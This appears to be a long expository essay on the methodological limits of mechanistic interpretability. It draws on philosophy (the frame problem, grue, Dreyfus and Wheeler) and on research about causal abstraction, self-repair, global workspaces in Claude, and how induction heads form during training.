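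Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every network has a unique idealised explanation, contained in its own calculations. The XOR result is compatible with this claim, since it shows only that the tests researchers usually apply do not identify that explanation. Their stricter standard of explanatory faithfulness would exclude any circuit whose neurons behave differently when the rest of the network is missing. Choosing the smallest circuit is easier but less convincing. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one extra node would be a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one.

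### A dead salmon in the scanner

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to respond to the task. These were false positives, which arose because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, 10,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 500 of them.

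Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT, a Google language model, that had random weights instead of trained ones. Several patterns in its activity correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a probe (a small classifier trained on the network's activity) could predict this better than chance. They also cite findings that sparse autoencoders can produce features that look interpretable from random transformers.

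A random network differs from a dead fish in that its activity depends on the words it receives. If a review contains the word "dreadful", the network's activity will carry some trace of the word, and the probe can learn to use it. The probe may therefore find real information, but the probe, not the network, computes that the review is unfavourable.

Correcting for the number of tests would not solve this. Méloux and colleagues say the underlying cause is that records of a network's activity often fit many different explanations. As a first safeguard, which they call "a very low bar", they recommend applying each method to a copy of the network with random weights and accepting only findings that are clearly stronger than those from the copy. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and substantially reduced the remaining effects.

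### Maps between networks and algorithms

Causal abstraction is meant to avoid the weakness of probes by testing the effects of interventions. Researchers start with an algorithm and a map that links each of its steps to part of the network's activity. If the map is right, changing a step in the algorithm should have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activity in the network.

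In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm for the indirect-object task with a single inner step. This step records whether the names come in the order ABBA ("Juana and Kristi … Kristi gave it to") or ABAB ("Juana and Kristi … Juana gave it to"). The algorithm then outputs the first name for ABBA and the second for ABAB.

To test this algorithm, researchers take the network's activity $h$ at some layer and transform it into a new list of numbers $z = \phi(h)$. They assign some of these numbers to the step that records the order. They then run the network on two sentences, a base and a source, and combine the results:

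$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(z_{\text{order}}^{\text{source}},\; z_{\text{rest}}^{\text{base}}\big)$$

The network continues from $h'$ instead of its own activity. If the base sentence is about Juana and Kristi in the order ABBA, the network would normally continue with "Juana". If the source sentence has the order ABAB, the swap should change the answer to "Kristi". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the name the algorithm predicts.

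Researchers usually train $\phi$ to maximise this accuracy, and they normally allow only linear maps, which in effect rotate the activity. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. Sutter and colleagues prove that without it, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the same task, whatever steps the algorithm uses. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activity, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activity that leads to it.

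The proof works because of these two assumptions. If every prompt produces a different $h$, then $h$ contains enough information to determine what the algorithm would do with that prompt. A sufficiently complicated $\phi$ can have the algorithm's answers built into it, so that after each swap $\phi^{-1}$ returns some activity from which the network outputs the required name. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every answer, because the map determines which answer goes with which input.

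The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a map from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps for the Pythia language models and measured their accuracy on held-out examples. With a complicated non-linear map, the algorithm matched networks with random weights perfectly at every size they tried. It also matched the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task, though less accurately. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results at every stage before and after that point.

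The experiments did not succeed with every algorithm. In another task, a small network had to compare two pairs of inputs. One candidate algorithm copied the first input and did everything else in a single step, and its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for all the maps. The researchers suspect their non-linear map was not powerful enough.

A powerful map can act as a homunculus outside the network, because the map itself can contain the ability to tell ABBA from ABAB while researchers credit the model with it. Linear maps did much better, since they came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model. But some networks probably represent some information non-linearly, and researchers who allow only linear maps will miss it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

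### Labels that need a reader

Language models now write many of the labels for other models' features. Typically, researchers show a language model some passages in which a feature is active and ask it for a short description. They can check the description by having a language model use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text.

This check has the same weakness as a powerful map. Suppose a feature is labelled "the correct answer to a multiple-choice question". A capable model can use the label to predict that the feature will be active on "1945" for a question about when the Second World War ended and on "1865" for one about the American Civil War, but only because it has learned when those wars ended. The prediction will be accurate if the label fits, but it doesn't explain how the network under study finds the right date, because the capable model found it independently.

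Human readers do the same thing without noticing. In discussing the idea of pain, Dennett pointed out that a meaningful name makes a gap in the mechanism hard to see. An automatic labeller fills such a gap as easily as a human reader does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's programs are safer in this respect, because they run without the language model that wrote them and follow rules that anyone can inspect.

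A labeller may also know the expected explanation in advance. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit with its name movers and S-inhibition heads. The answer refers to published accounts and credits the discovery to Anthropic, although Wang and most of the other authors worked at Redwood Research. An automated system that correctly describes a famous circuit may have remembered the description rather than worked it out.

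According to the same answer, the S-inhibition heads directly suppress the score of the subject's name. Wang and colleagues report that these heads instead change where the name movers attend. The difference is easy to overlook because both mechanisms would favour "Mary", but GPT-5's summary leaves out the step in which the network selects one name over the other.

### Fridgeons and grue

Philosophers have long known that strange enough categories can make almost any pattern appear or disappear. Fodor used this point against a popular answer to the frame problem, the assumption that most facts stay the same when something happens. He defined a fridgeon as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Switching on the refrigerator turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, so a robot that tracked fridgeons would have to update a fact about each particle. Nobody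 would build such a robot, but Fodor wanted to know what general principle excludes fridgeons and allows ordinary properties. Without one, the assumption that few facts change is useful only because the designer has already chosen sensible facts.

Nelson Goodman had raised a similar problem about prediction. He called something "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore supports both descriptions, but "green" implies that an emerald first examined after that date will be green, while "grue" implies that it will be blue.

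Applying these examples to neural networks is an inference, but the parallel is close. A region of activity defined to contain exactly the states produced by ABBA sentences, however scattered they are, is much like a fridgeon. It exists even in a random network, because every sentence produces some state and we can always draw a boundary around the ones we want. A "feature" defined this way will match any behaviour, so we learn nothing about the network from the match.

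We can't solve the problem by rejecting every category that looks odd. "Years up to 1986" resembles Goodman's invented categories, but it describes Luger and colleagues' attention head for split years better than "years" does. Goodman also pointed out that "green" looks just as odd to someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", because they would have to mention a date to define "green".

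A better standard would be to admit a category only if some later component of the network treats its members alike. An attention head can respond to a direction in a single step, but not to an arbitrary collection of scattered states. The standard would exclude most fridgeons without assuming that all information is linear, because an MLP layer can respond to some non-linear patterns. But several layers together can compute very complicated functions, so researchers would have to identify which component uses the category and how.

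### Counting the length of the whole explanation

Penalising complexity is a more general way to exclude artificial categories. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, build on the principle of minimum description length, which prefers whichever hypothesis needs the fewest bits in total to state both the hypothesis and the data it leaves unexplained. They look for the shortest explanation that meets a minimum standard of accuracy, which covers the behaviour of each part the explanation describes as well as the final output.

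They divide the length of an explanation into two costs:

$$L = L_{\text{rep}} + L_{\text{int}}$$

The representation cost $L_{\text{rep}}$ is the number of bits needed to state the parts and how they connect. The interpretation cost $L_{\text{int}}$ is the number needed to translate those parts into terms that people understand. A new decomposition of a network is an improvement only if the representation cost falls by at least as much as the interpretation cost rises. For example, if a new decomposition reduces the representation cost from 10,000 bits to 6,000 but raises the interpretation cost from 2,000 to 7,000, the whole explanation grows from 12,000 bits to 13,000.

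This suggests a way to deal with powerful maps, although it goes beyond what Gauderis and colleagues claim. An eight-layer non-linear map would count as part of the explanation, so all its weights would add to the explanation's length. If the map needs as many bits for a trained network as for a random one, then training has contributed nothing that shortens the explanation. A short linear map that works only after training would show that training has contributed something. Labels should be counted in the same way, because "the correct answer" is short only if we ignore everything the reader has to know.

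The standard is not fully objective. Gauderis and colleagues say that the representation cost depends only on the model, but the interpretation cost depends on the reader's goals and knowledge. An expert might need only 3,000 bits to interpret the new decomposition in the example, and would then be right to prefer it. Even the representation cost requires a choice of code, and they suggest one that favours structures people expect to find interpretable, such as sparse ones. Goodman's objection applies here too, because the length of a description depends on the vocabulary. Gauderis and colleagues leave practical methods for automating the search to future work.

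### Choices that follow the context

Researchers' interests determine which question they ask, but an explanation does not merely reflect those interests. Once Wang and colleagues had chosen their sentences, score and comparison, they could not choose which heads mattered, and they were surprised when the backup heads took over. The change in the circuit's score under zero ablation is likewise a fact about GPT-2, provided it is clear which question it answers. In their work on XOR, Méloux and colleagues add that several explanations may be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict and control a network.

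Choosing a behaviour, a score or a comparison is therefore harmless to the extent that researchers state the choice and limit their claims to match. It would be misleading to present the indirect-object circuit as an explanation of how GPT-2 predicts who receives a drink, because the comparison held constant the fact that someone does. The explanation is incomplete, but researchers can extend it with a wider comparison. A cut-off is usually harmless too, because researchers can measure how much it leaves out.

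An account becomes circular if the choices behind it have to change with the context for it to work. If researchers decide for each new prompt which features to merge or which heads to call relevant, their decisions supply the context-sensitivity that the account is meant to explain. The same problem can arise when a person or language model reinterprets a label each time it appears, or when a map trained to reproduce an algorithm's answers adjusts to the context automatically.

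Fixing every choice before looking at new prompts removes much of this danger, but a fixed map or label can still contain the ability. Sutter and colleagues fixed their maps before testing them on new sentences of the same kind, and the maps passed even in networks with random weights. The new prompts therefore have to differ in a way that matters, as the sentence about Mary's good day did, and the same procedure has to fail on a network with random weights. The indirect-object circuit would face a harder test if researchers had to state in advance, as operations a program could carry out, what each head would do in a sentence with three people, two drinks and a pronoun.

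## Open-ended contexts and interaction between components

Asking researchers to predict what each head will do assumes that each head does something they can describe separately. Some philosophers doubt this for any system that handles an open-ended range of contexts. They suspect that the parts of such a system change one another so much that none has a role of its own.

### Simon's rooms and cubicles

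Herbert Simon described in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) when we can understand a complex system through its parts. He imagined a building with good insulation between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If $T_i$ is the temperature of cubicle $i$, then

$$\frac{dT_i}{dt} = \sum_j k_{ij}\,(T_j - T_i)$$

where $k_{ij}$ measures how easily heat passes between cubicles $i$ and $j$. It is large within a room and small between rooms.

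Suppose the two cubicles in one room start at 16 and 24 degrees, and the two in the next room start at 8 and 12. The first pair soon settles near 20 and the second near 10, almost unaffected by the other room. Both rooms then drift slowly towards 15, and we can predict this drift from the average temperature of each room alone. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. Their subsystems behave almost independently in the short run, and in the long run each depends only on the aggregate behaviour of the others.

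Simon expected near-decomposability in nature because he thought evolution favours systems made of stable units. He gave the example of a watchmaker who is interrupted while working. The watchmaker loses little work if he builds watches from finished units of ten parts, but has to start again if he assembles a thousand parts in one go. Training adjusts all of a neural network's weights together, so Simon's argument does not establish that a language model will be nearly decomposable.

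### Parts that keep changing one another

The philosopher Andy Clark introduced the term "continuous reciprocal causation" in 1997 for systems at the other extreme. In Wheeler's summary, each part's contribution helps determine those of many other parts and also depends on them, and all these contributions may change radically over time. In Simon's building, the partitions would grow thicker or thinner as the temperatures changed, so there would be no fixed way to group the cubicles into rooms.

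Wheeler's example is the GasNet, a small artificial neural network that controls a robot. Its neurons send signals along connections, and some also release a virtual gas, which spreads and changes how all the nearby neurons respond to their inputs. The signals also trigger the release of more gas. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design GasNets for simple tasks such as homing in on a target. Many of the successful ones have only a few receptors and neurons, yet their activity over time is complex. Some contain groups of neurons whose rate of oscillation depends on how the gas spreads.

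Wheeler needs such systems because special-purpose mechanisms like the cricket's seem unable to explain how an agent switches between contexts that nobody could list in advance. A system that can reorganise large numbers of its parts might be able to switch in this way. He thinks continuous reciprocal causation plausibly underlies this ability, but admits that the evidence is far from decisive.

This proposal conflicts with explanations that rely on representations, which need some parts to produce information and others to use it. Wheeler describes a robot in which one module uses the robot's own movement to make a temporary map of obstacles, another combines the map with the direction of a light to choose a heading, and a third turns the heading into motion. The more the parts of a system reshape one another, the harder it is to find parts with distinct and lasting roles like these. Features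 in a language model are also supposed to be representations. Applying the argument to them is an inference, but if it holds, decomposition into features would fail in the systems that handle new contexts best.

Wheeler limits the conflict to a single mechanism at a single time. A system could use both kinds of mechanism or alternate between them. Preliminary analysis suggests that some GasNets go through modular and non-modular phases.

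### Dreyfus's criticism and Wheeler's reply

Dreyfus objects to Wheeler keeping any representations. He argues that "all representational states are part of the problem", because a robot that stores maps to guide its actions still has to retrieve and revise the ones that are relevant now.

Dreyfus prefers the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of how a rabbit recognises smells. After each sniff, activity across the whole olfactory bulb settles into one of several stable patterns, called attractors, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. When the rabbit learns a new smell, all the other patterns shift a little. Freeman argues that the pattern for a carrot reflects the rabbit's past experience with carrots and readies the rabbit to eat this one, rather than representing the carrot. The whole set of attractors collapses and forms again with each sniff, which Dreyfus thinks could explain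 how an animal stays open to situations at the edge of its attention.

Wheeler agrees that Freeman's model is a case of continuous reciprocal causation, and admits neglecting the background familiarity with the world that Dreyfus emphasises. But he denies that every representation raises the frame problem. The robot's map records only which directions to avoid, and the robot makes a new one for each movement, so it doesn't have to work out whether the map is relevant. In his view, special-purpose mechanisms explain relevance within a context, reciprocal causation explains switching between contexts, and neither is more basic.

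The reply succeeds for this robot because it has only one task. If it had maps for a hundred tasks, something would have to determine which kind to make. Wheeler attributes this choice to reciprocal causation but doesn't explain step by step how it would happen. Dreyfus leaves a similar gap. He says that familiar situations "summon" us when they become relevant, which describes the experience of noticing something that matters. In a later chapter, *Naturalizing Dasein and other (Alleged) Heresies*, Wheeler distinguishes understanding what it is to be at home in a world from understanding the causes that make this possible. A mechanistic explanation has to provide the second kind of understanding, whereas Dreyfus's description provides the first. Freeman's attractors are at least a candidate for a causal explanation, although Dreyfus concedes that a computer model would also need a detailed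 account of our bodies, needs and culture before things could matter to it as they do to us.

### Feedback in a transformer

Wheeler lists orderly feed-forward processing among the features that restrict what a network can do. A transformer has this feature because, during one forward pass, influence runs only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones. If one head affects another, the second cannot affect the first in the same pass, so strictly reciprocal causation is impossible.

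Feedback begins when the model generates text, because each token it produces becomes the input at the next position. This feedback is narrow because a head in layer 5 can read only the output of the first four layers at earlier positions, so anything computed in layer 40 can reach layer 5 only through the token produced. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits. The feedback is closer to Simon's rooms, which affect one another only through their averages, than to a gas that spreads through the whole network. But a model may repeat this loop thousands of times while it writes out its reasoning, and an attribution graph for a single output token covers only one pass.

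A system without feedback can be harder to decompose than one with it. If two parts influence each other, with $x = 1 + y/2$ and $y = x/2$, the solution is $x = 4/3$ and $y = 2/3$. We can follow the influence round the loop as the sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + \dots = 4/3$, so each part has a clear role despite the feedback. The product $z = abc$ has no feedback. But if all three factors are 2, setting any one of them to zero removes the whole value of 8, so it makes no sense to ask how much of the 8 belongs to $a$.

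Parts are therefore hard to separate when the effect of one depends heavily on the others, with or without loops. Such dependence is common in transformers. The attention weights have the same role as the $k_{ij}$ in Simon's equation, but the model recomputes them from the current vectors, as if the temperatures set the thickness of the partitions.

Still, $z = abc$ is a good explanation of $z$. It doesn't give each factor a share of $z$, but we can use it to work out what happens if any factor changes. Similarly, the designers of a GasNet know the rule by which gas alters a neuron, however complicated the resulting activity becomes. The objection from reciprocal causation applies to explanations that give each part a fixed contribution. An explanation of how each part responds to the others can avoid this objection if the rules are simple enough for people to follow their combined effects.

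### Self-repair

Disabling a component shows how much its role depends on the others. In GPT-2 small, backup heads took over when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, which normally copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model. When they disabled an attention layer on prompts that asked for a fact, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. The model's developers had not used dropout, which randomly disables units during training and might have taught the model to cope with missing parts.

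Self-repair makes a component's contribution ambiguous. Suppose a head adds 2 to the score of the right answer, and later heads add an extra 1.5 when it is missing. The head contributes 2 if researchers measure what it writes, but seems to contribute only 0.5 if they disable it and measure the change in the output. Both figures are correct, but only the second includes the later heads' reaction. To separate the head's own effect from that reaction, researchers can disable the head while holding the later heads at their original activity. The score then falls by the full 2.

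Later measurements make the effect look less like a coordinated repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda disabled individual heads in several families of models on ordinary training text. The compensation was usually incomplete, varied widely between prompts, and sometimes exceeded the original effect. Part of it came from rescaling the vector before the final output. If removing a head shortens that vector from 10 to 9, rescaling enlarges the rest by 11 per cent. Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling could restore up to 30 per cent of a head's direct effect.

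*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) identifies another source of self-repair. One head in GPT-2 small lowers the score of a word if earlier layers are about to predict it and it has already appeared in the text. With the name movers disabled, the earlier layers predict "Mary" less strongly, so this head lowers her score by less. The head is following the same rule as before, even though it seems to compensate for the missing heads. The paper attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair in the Mary and John task to this mechanism.

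A component can thus have a stable role even when removing it makes little difference. Self-repair mainly undermines the shortcut of ranking components by how much removing them degrades the output. McGrath and colleagues report that disabling a layer usually affected only a few later layers, so the model they studied was more like Simon's building than its self-repair might suggest.

### Words that acquire new neighbours

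A context can also change how a model's representations relate to one another. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They placed ordinary words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a square grid and generated a long sequence by moving repeatedly from one word to a neighbouring word. They gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B only this sequence. To predict the next word, it had to infer which words were neighbours on the grid, and their positions were unrelated to their usual meanings.

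The researchers averaged the model's vectors for each word over a recent stretch of text and plotted the averages along the directions in which they varied most. With a short sequence, the layout reflected what the model had learned in training. Once the sequence was long enough, the layout changed quite suddenly and the words formed a grid. Rings and hexagonal grids produced similar results. When the researchers scrambled the order of the days of the week, the new order appeared in the vectors, but the familiar order remained and still accounted for more of the variation.

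This is a problem for labels that researchers derive from ordinary text. "Fruit" may still correctly describe a feature on "apple", but it leaves out that in this prompt the apple is next to the sand. A list of such labels would not show the structure the model needs for its prediction.

Yet a fixed operation could produce a new structure. Suppose six words, A to F, stand in a row, and their vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If attention heads add half of each neighbour's vector to every word, B becomes B + (A + C)/2, and the others change in the same way. The cosine similarity is now 0.67 between B and C, 0.17 between B and D, and still 0 between B and E. The vectors now reflect the order of the row, although the rule does not specify that order. Park and colleagues' layouts do not establish that Llama works this way, but they show that a decomposition should include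 the operations that create relations between features, since a dictionary of features leaves those operations out.

### Specialists that compete to broadcast

Wheeler looked for context-switching in systems without separable parts. A rival proposal, based on global workspace theory, keeps the parts and adds a shared channel between them. The psychologist Bernard Baars developed the theory to explain consciousness. It holds that the brain contains many specialised processes that work in parallel and compete for access to a workspace of limited capacity. The winner's content becomes available to all of them. In *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (2005), Murray Shanahan and Baars argue that this arrangement answers Fodor's version of the frame problem.

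Fodor's difficulty was that anything a person knows might matter, and a central process could never check it all. Shanahan and Baars reply that no central process has to. Specialist processes work in parallel, each responding to the current broadcast if it can contribute something, and only the winner affects the single train of thought. They pay particular attention to analogies, in which a useful idea may come from an entirely different subject. A specialist process can supply that idea without a deliberate search of the subject.

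Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report something comparable in Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for internal states that dispose the model to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream $h$ at position $t$ affects the final layer at the same and later positions $t'$, and averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

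$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the matrix that produces the output scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers define the J-space as the set of states that consist of a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. The J-space never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

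This small part strongly influences reasoning. When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" becomes active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, Sonnet 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the replacement 70 per cent of the time.

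The same content can also serve several purposes, as expected of a broadcast. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly active.

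### What enters the workspace

One experiment bears on context-sensitivity because it kept the text the same and changed only the task. When the model had to continue a passage with lines of equal width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the width of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". When they asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F". Shifting the numbers in the J-space from the forties to the sixties changed these answers to "65" and "S" but did not change where the model broke its lines. The model evidently had information about the line width in every case, and the task determined whether that information entered the workspace.

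There are also signs that concepts compete. When the researchers gave the model artificial blends of two country names, activity in early layers changed gradually with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, activity stayed close to the pattern for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were in the J-space at any one time. In another list, eight animals were followed by colours, and a single colour removed most of the animals from the J-space.

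Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found the theory's whole architecture. They have no evidence that the rest of the model consists of separate specialists, and the broadcast runs forward through the layers rather than in a loop. They are unsure whether the competition resembles the one in the brain. Their method identifies only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it ranks these by strength without showing how they are related. A readout might contain "banana", "strawberry" and "yellow" without showing which fruit is yellow, information needed to answer a question about the colour of one of them.

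Two cognitive neuroscientists, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, examined the results in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary invited by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they had helped develop and test the model of the brain that inspired much of the work. Dehaene and Naccache write that the report was still changing while they discussed it with one of its authors, partly because of their questions. Their commentary is therefore criticism from people close to the work and does not replicate it.

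The workspace also seems to play little part in some kinds of selection. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but scores on standard multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about the end of World War II may therefore not have depended on a workspace either, although this result comes from a different model.

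### Does competition explain relevance?

Competition explains how a system can settle on one item without a judge who examines them all, but not why the winner is usually the item the task requires. The softmax in an attention head is a kind of competition, but that does not explain why "1945" scored higher than "1865". In a workspace, the same question arises about how strongly each specialist competes.

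Moving the question there can still be progress. A specialist in names might compete more strongly the more closely a stored name matches the current broadcast. This would require only comparing the two, without determining whether the situation calls for a name, and so would discharge part of the homunculus in the way Dennett recommends. The account would be circular if each specialist instead competed according to how relevant its content was.

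Even a simple comparison of bids requires a common scale. If the specialist for names bids 3 and the one for dates bids 5, the date wins, but something must have made these numbers comparable and made 5 the right bid for a date in this context. A fixed scale could suit familiar situations and fail in a new one. The theory has a partial answer, because each broadcast changes what the specialists offer next, so sensitivity to context need not come from the scale alone. The regress is also less of a problem when each round depends only on earlier ones, as each layer of a transformer does. But the theory still needs an account of how one broadcast raises the right bids for the next.

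Gurnee and colleagues have not done this for language models. They write that some analogue of attentional selection seems to operate, but that they "have not identified the underlying mechanism". The line-width experiment would be a good place to look for it. Researchers could find the heads that bring the number into the J-space and split their attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, as Kamath and colleagues did for Aunt Sally. If the scores depended on features for words such as "how many" and "characters", the selection would rest on a comparison anyone could carry out.

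## Training as the source of sensitivity to relevance

Suppose researchers found that the heads bringing a line's width into the workspace depend on a match between "how many" and a stored number. They would know how the model selects the number, but not why training produced this match rather than one between "how many" and the nearest adjective.

Frank Rosenblatt, who built some of the first neural networks in the 1950s, distinguished between asking what logical structure a system needs to have some property and asking what kind of system could evolve that property. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), quote his claim that in some cases "the second question can be solved without having an answer to the first". Language models are such a case, since developers can train a context-sensitive model without knowing how it will work.

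### How prediction errors change a match

During training, the model predicts each next token in an existing text. Gradient descent then changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. For one attention head at one reading position, calculus shows the effect on its score $s_j$ for each source position $j$:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(b_j - \bar b)$$

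Here $L$ is the loss, $a_j$ is the head's current attention weight on position $j$, $b_j$ is how fast the loss would fall if the head copied more from that position, and $\bar b$ is the attention-weighted average of the $b_j$. Training therefore raises a position's score if copying from it would help more than what the head copies now.

Suppose an untrained head gives each of the three dates in the question about World War II a weight of one third. Copying from "1945" would help by 2, and copying from either of the other dates would hurt by 1. The average effect is 0, so the push is about +0.67 for "1945" and −0.33 for each of the others.

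The head recomputes its scores for every text, so gradient descent cannot store this correction as a score. It has to change the matrices. If we treat $W_{QK}$ as a single adjustable matrix, the change is proportional to

$$\sum_j a_j\,(b_j - \bar b)\; x_i x_j^\top$$

This strengthens the match between the features active at the reading position $i$ and those active at "1945". Many of those features, such as one for being the second option, were active by coincidence. In the next quiz the answer may be the first option, and training then weakens the coincidental match. But training strengthens the match between an event and a date linked to it nearly every time. After billions of tokens, the head keeps the matches that reduced errors on balance, although no component ever assessed relevance.

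Training is exhaustive, like Dennett's robot R2D1, because it applies its rule to every position and every weight. But it happens before anyone uses the model, so it does not face the robot's deadline. Training can also compare each prediction with the actual next token, which the finished model cannot do.

Any explanation of how a network selects what is relevant is open to Dreyfus's regress, because the mechanism that selects may need another mechanism to guide it. Training explains why the network is tuned as it is without facing this regress, since gradient descent needs only an error and a rule for reducing it. But this doesn't explain how the network selects, which was Wheeler's complaint about theories that simply attribute the ability to evolution and learning.

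### When induction heads form

Researchers know most about the training of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) tracks 34 transformers through training. It measures in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in its context, by how much lower the model's loss is on the 500th token than on the 50th.

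In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 at first and rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the actual token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position as at the earlier one. Induction heads formed during the same period. The difference never grew much in one-layer models, in which standard induction heads cannot form.

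Two events that happen together may have a common cause. For instance, the models might have learned in this window to combine layers in general, which would help with much else besides induction. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the token before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

The factor $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1, and training sets it separately for each head. A single layer can then perform induction, because the key at "Sally" can carry information about "Aunt" without help from an earlier head. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than they otherwise did. Barez and colleagues point out that disabling a head in a finished model shows only that the model depends on it at that stage, whereas intervening on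 how the head forms can show that its formation caused the ability to develop.

The evidence was strongest for small models without MLP layers, where disabling induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For the largest models, the researchers had only about 15 training snapshots and ran no ablations.

On a passage from *Harry Potter*, the models were better after the window at completing "The Dursleys", a name the text had already used, but worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley". A component that recognised which name mattered would not have become worse at this, so training had instead taught the models to match earlier text in a way that improves prediction on average.

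Gradual tuning can produce a change this sudden. Singh, Moskovitz and Hill (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, held parts of a small network's activity fixed throughout training and found three subcircuits whose interaction produces the jump. A simplified case with two parts shows how this can happen. If the benefit is the product of their strengths, $ab$, training changes each strength at a rate proportional to the other. When both are 0.01, they grow slowly, but every increase in one speeds up the other's growth, so the benefit eventually rises rapidly.

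### Which texts strengthen the match

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) changed the training data and kept the task the same. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence showed eight characters with their labels, followed by one character that the transformer had to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the final character also appeared three times among the eight, so the model could instead copy its label from earlier in the sequence.

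The researchers tested which method a model had learned by giving it two characters it had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random for each sequence, so that it could not have stored the answer in its weights. Models did better on this test when more of their training sequences were bursty, and when the number of training characters rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800 with rotated and mirrored copies. Giving each character several possible labels also helped, as long as the label stayed the same within a sequence. All these changes make memorising less useful relative to looking back, so the results are what one would expect if training strengthens whatever reduces error.

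Most models were good at either looking back or memorising, but not both. Models had both abilities when some characters were much more common than others, with the second most common appearing half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Words in natural languages roughly follow this distribution. Architecture also mattered, because recurrent networks of the same size never did better than chance on the new characters.

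Later work has made the conditions more precise. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training tokens before induction heads form depends on the batch size $B$ (the number of texts per update) and the context length $C$, but not noticeably on the size of the model:

$$N \approx e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

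When the batch size doubles, the heads therefore form after about 55 per cent more tokens. The window that Olsson and colleagues reported depends on such settings, so it can differ between models.

Aoyama and colleagues also trained models on artificial text in which they controlled frequency and reliability. Frequency is how often a token that has already appeared with some successor appears again, and reliability is how often the same successor then follows. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, 9 per cent of tokens complete a repeated pair. Swapping the two values gives the same percentage, but induction heads formed only in the first case. In the second case, a model could often have looked back to an earlier occurrence of the token, but copying the successor from there would usually have given the wrong prediction.

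They found that an uneven distribution of words mattered only near the boundary between data that produce induction heads and data that do not. Chan and colleagues had suggested a broader role for this unevenness, though the two studies used different tasks and measures.

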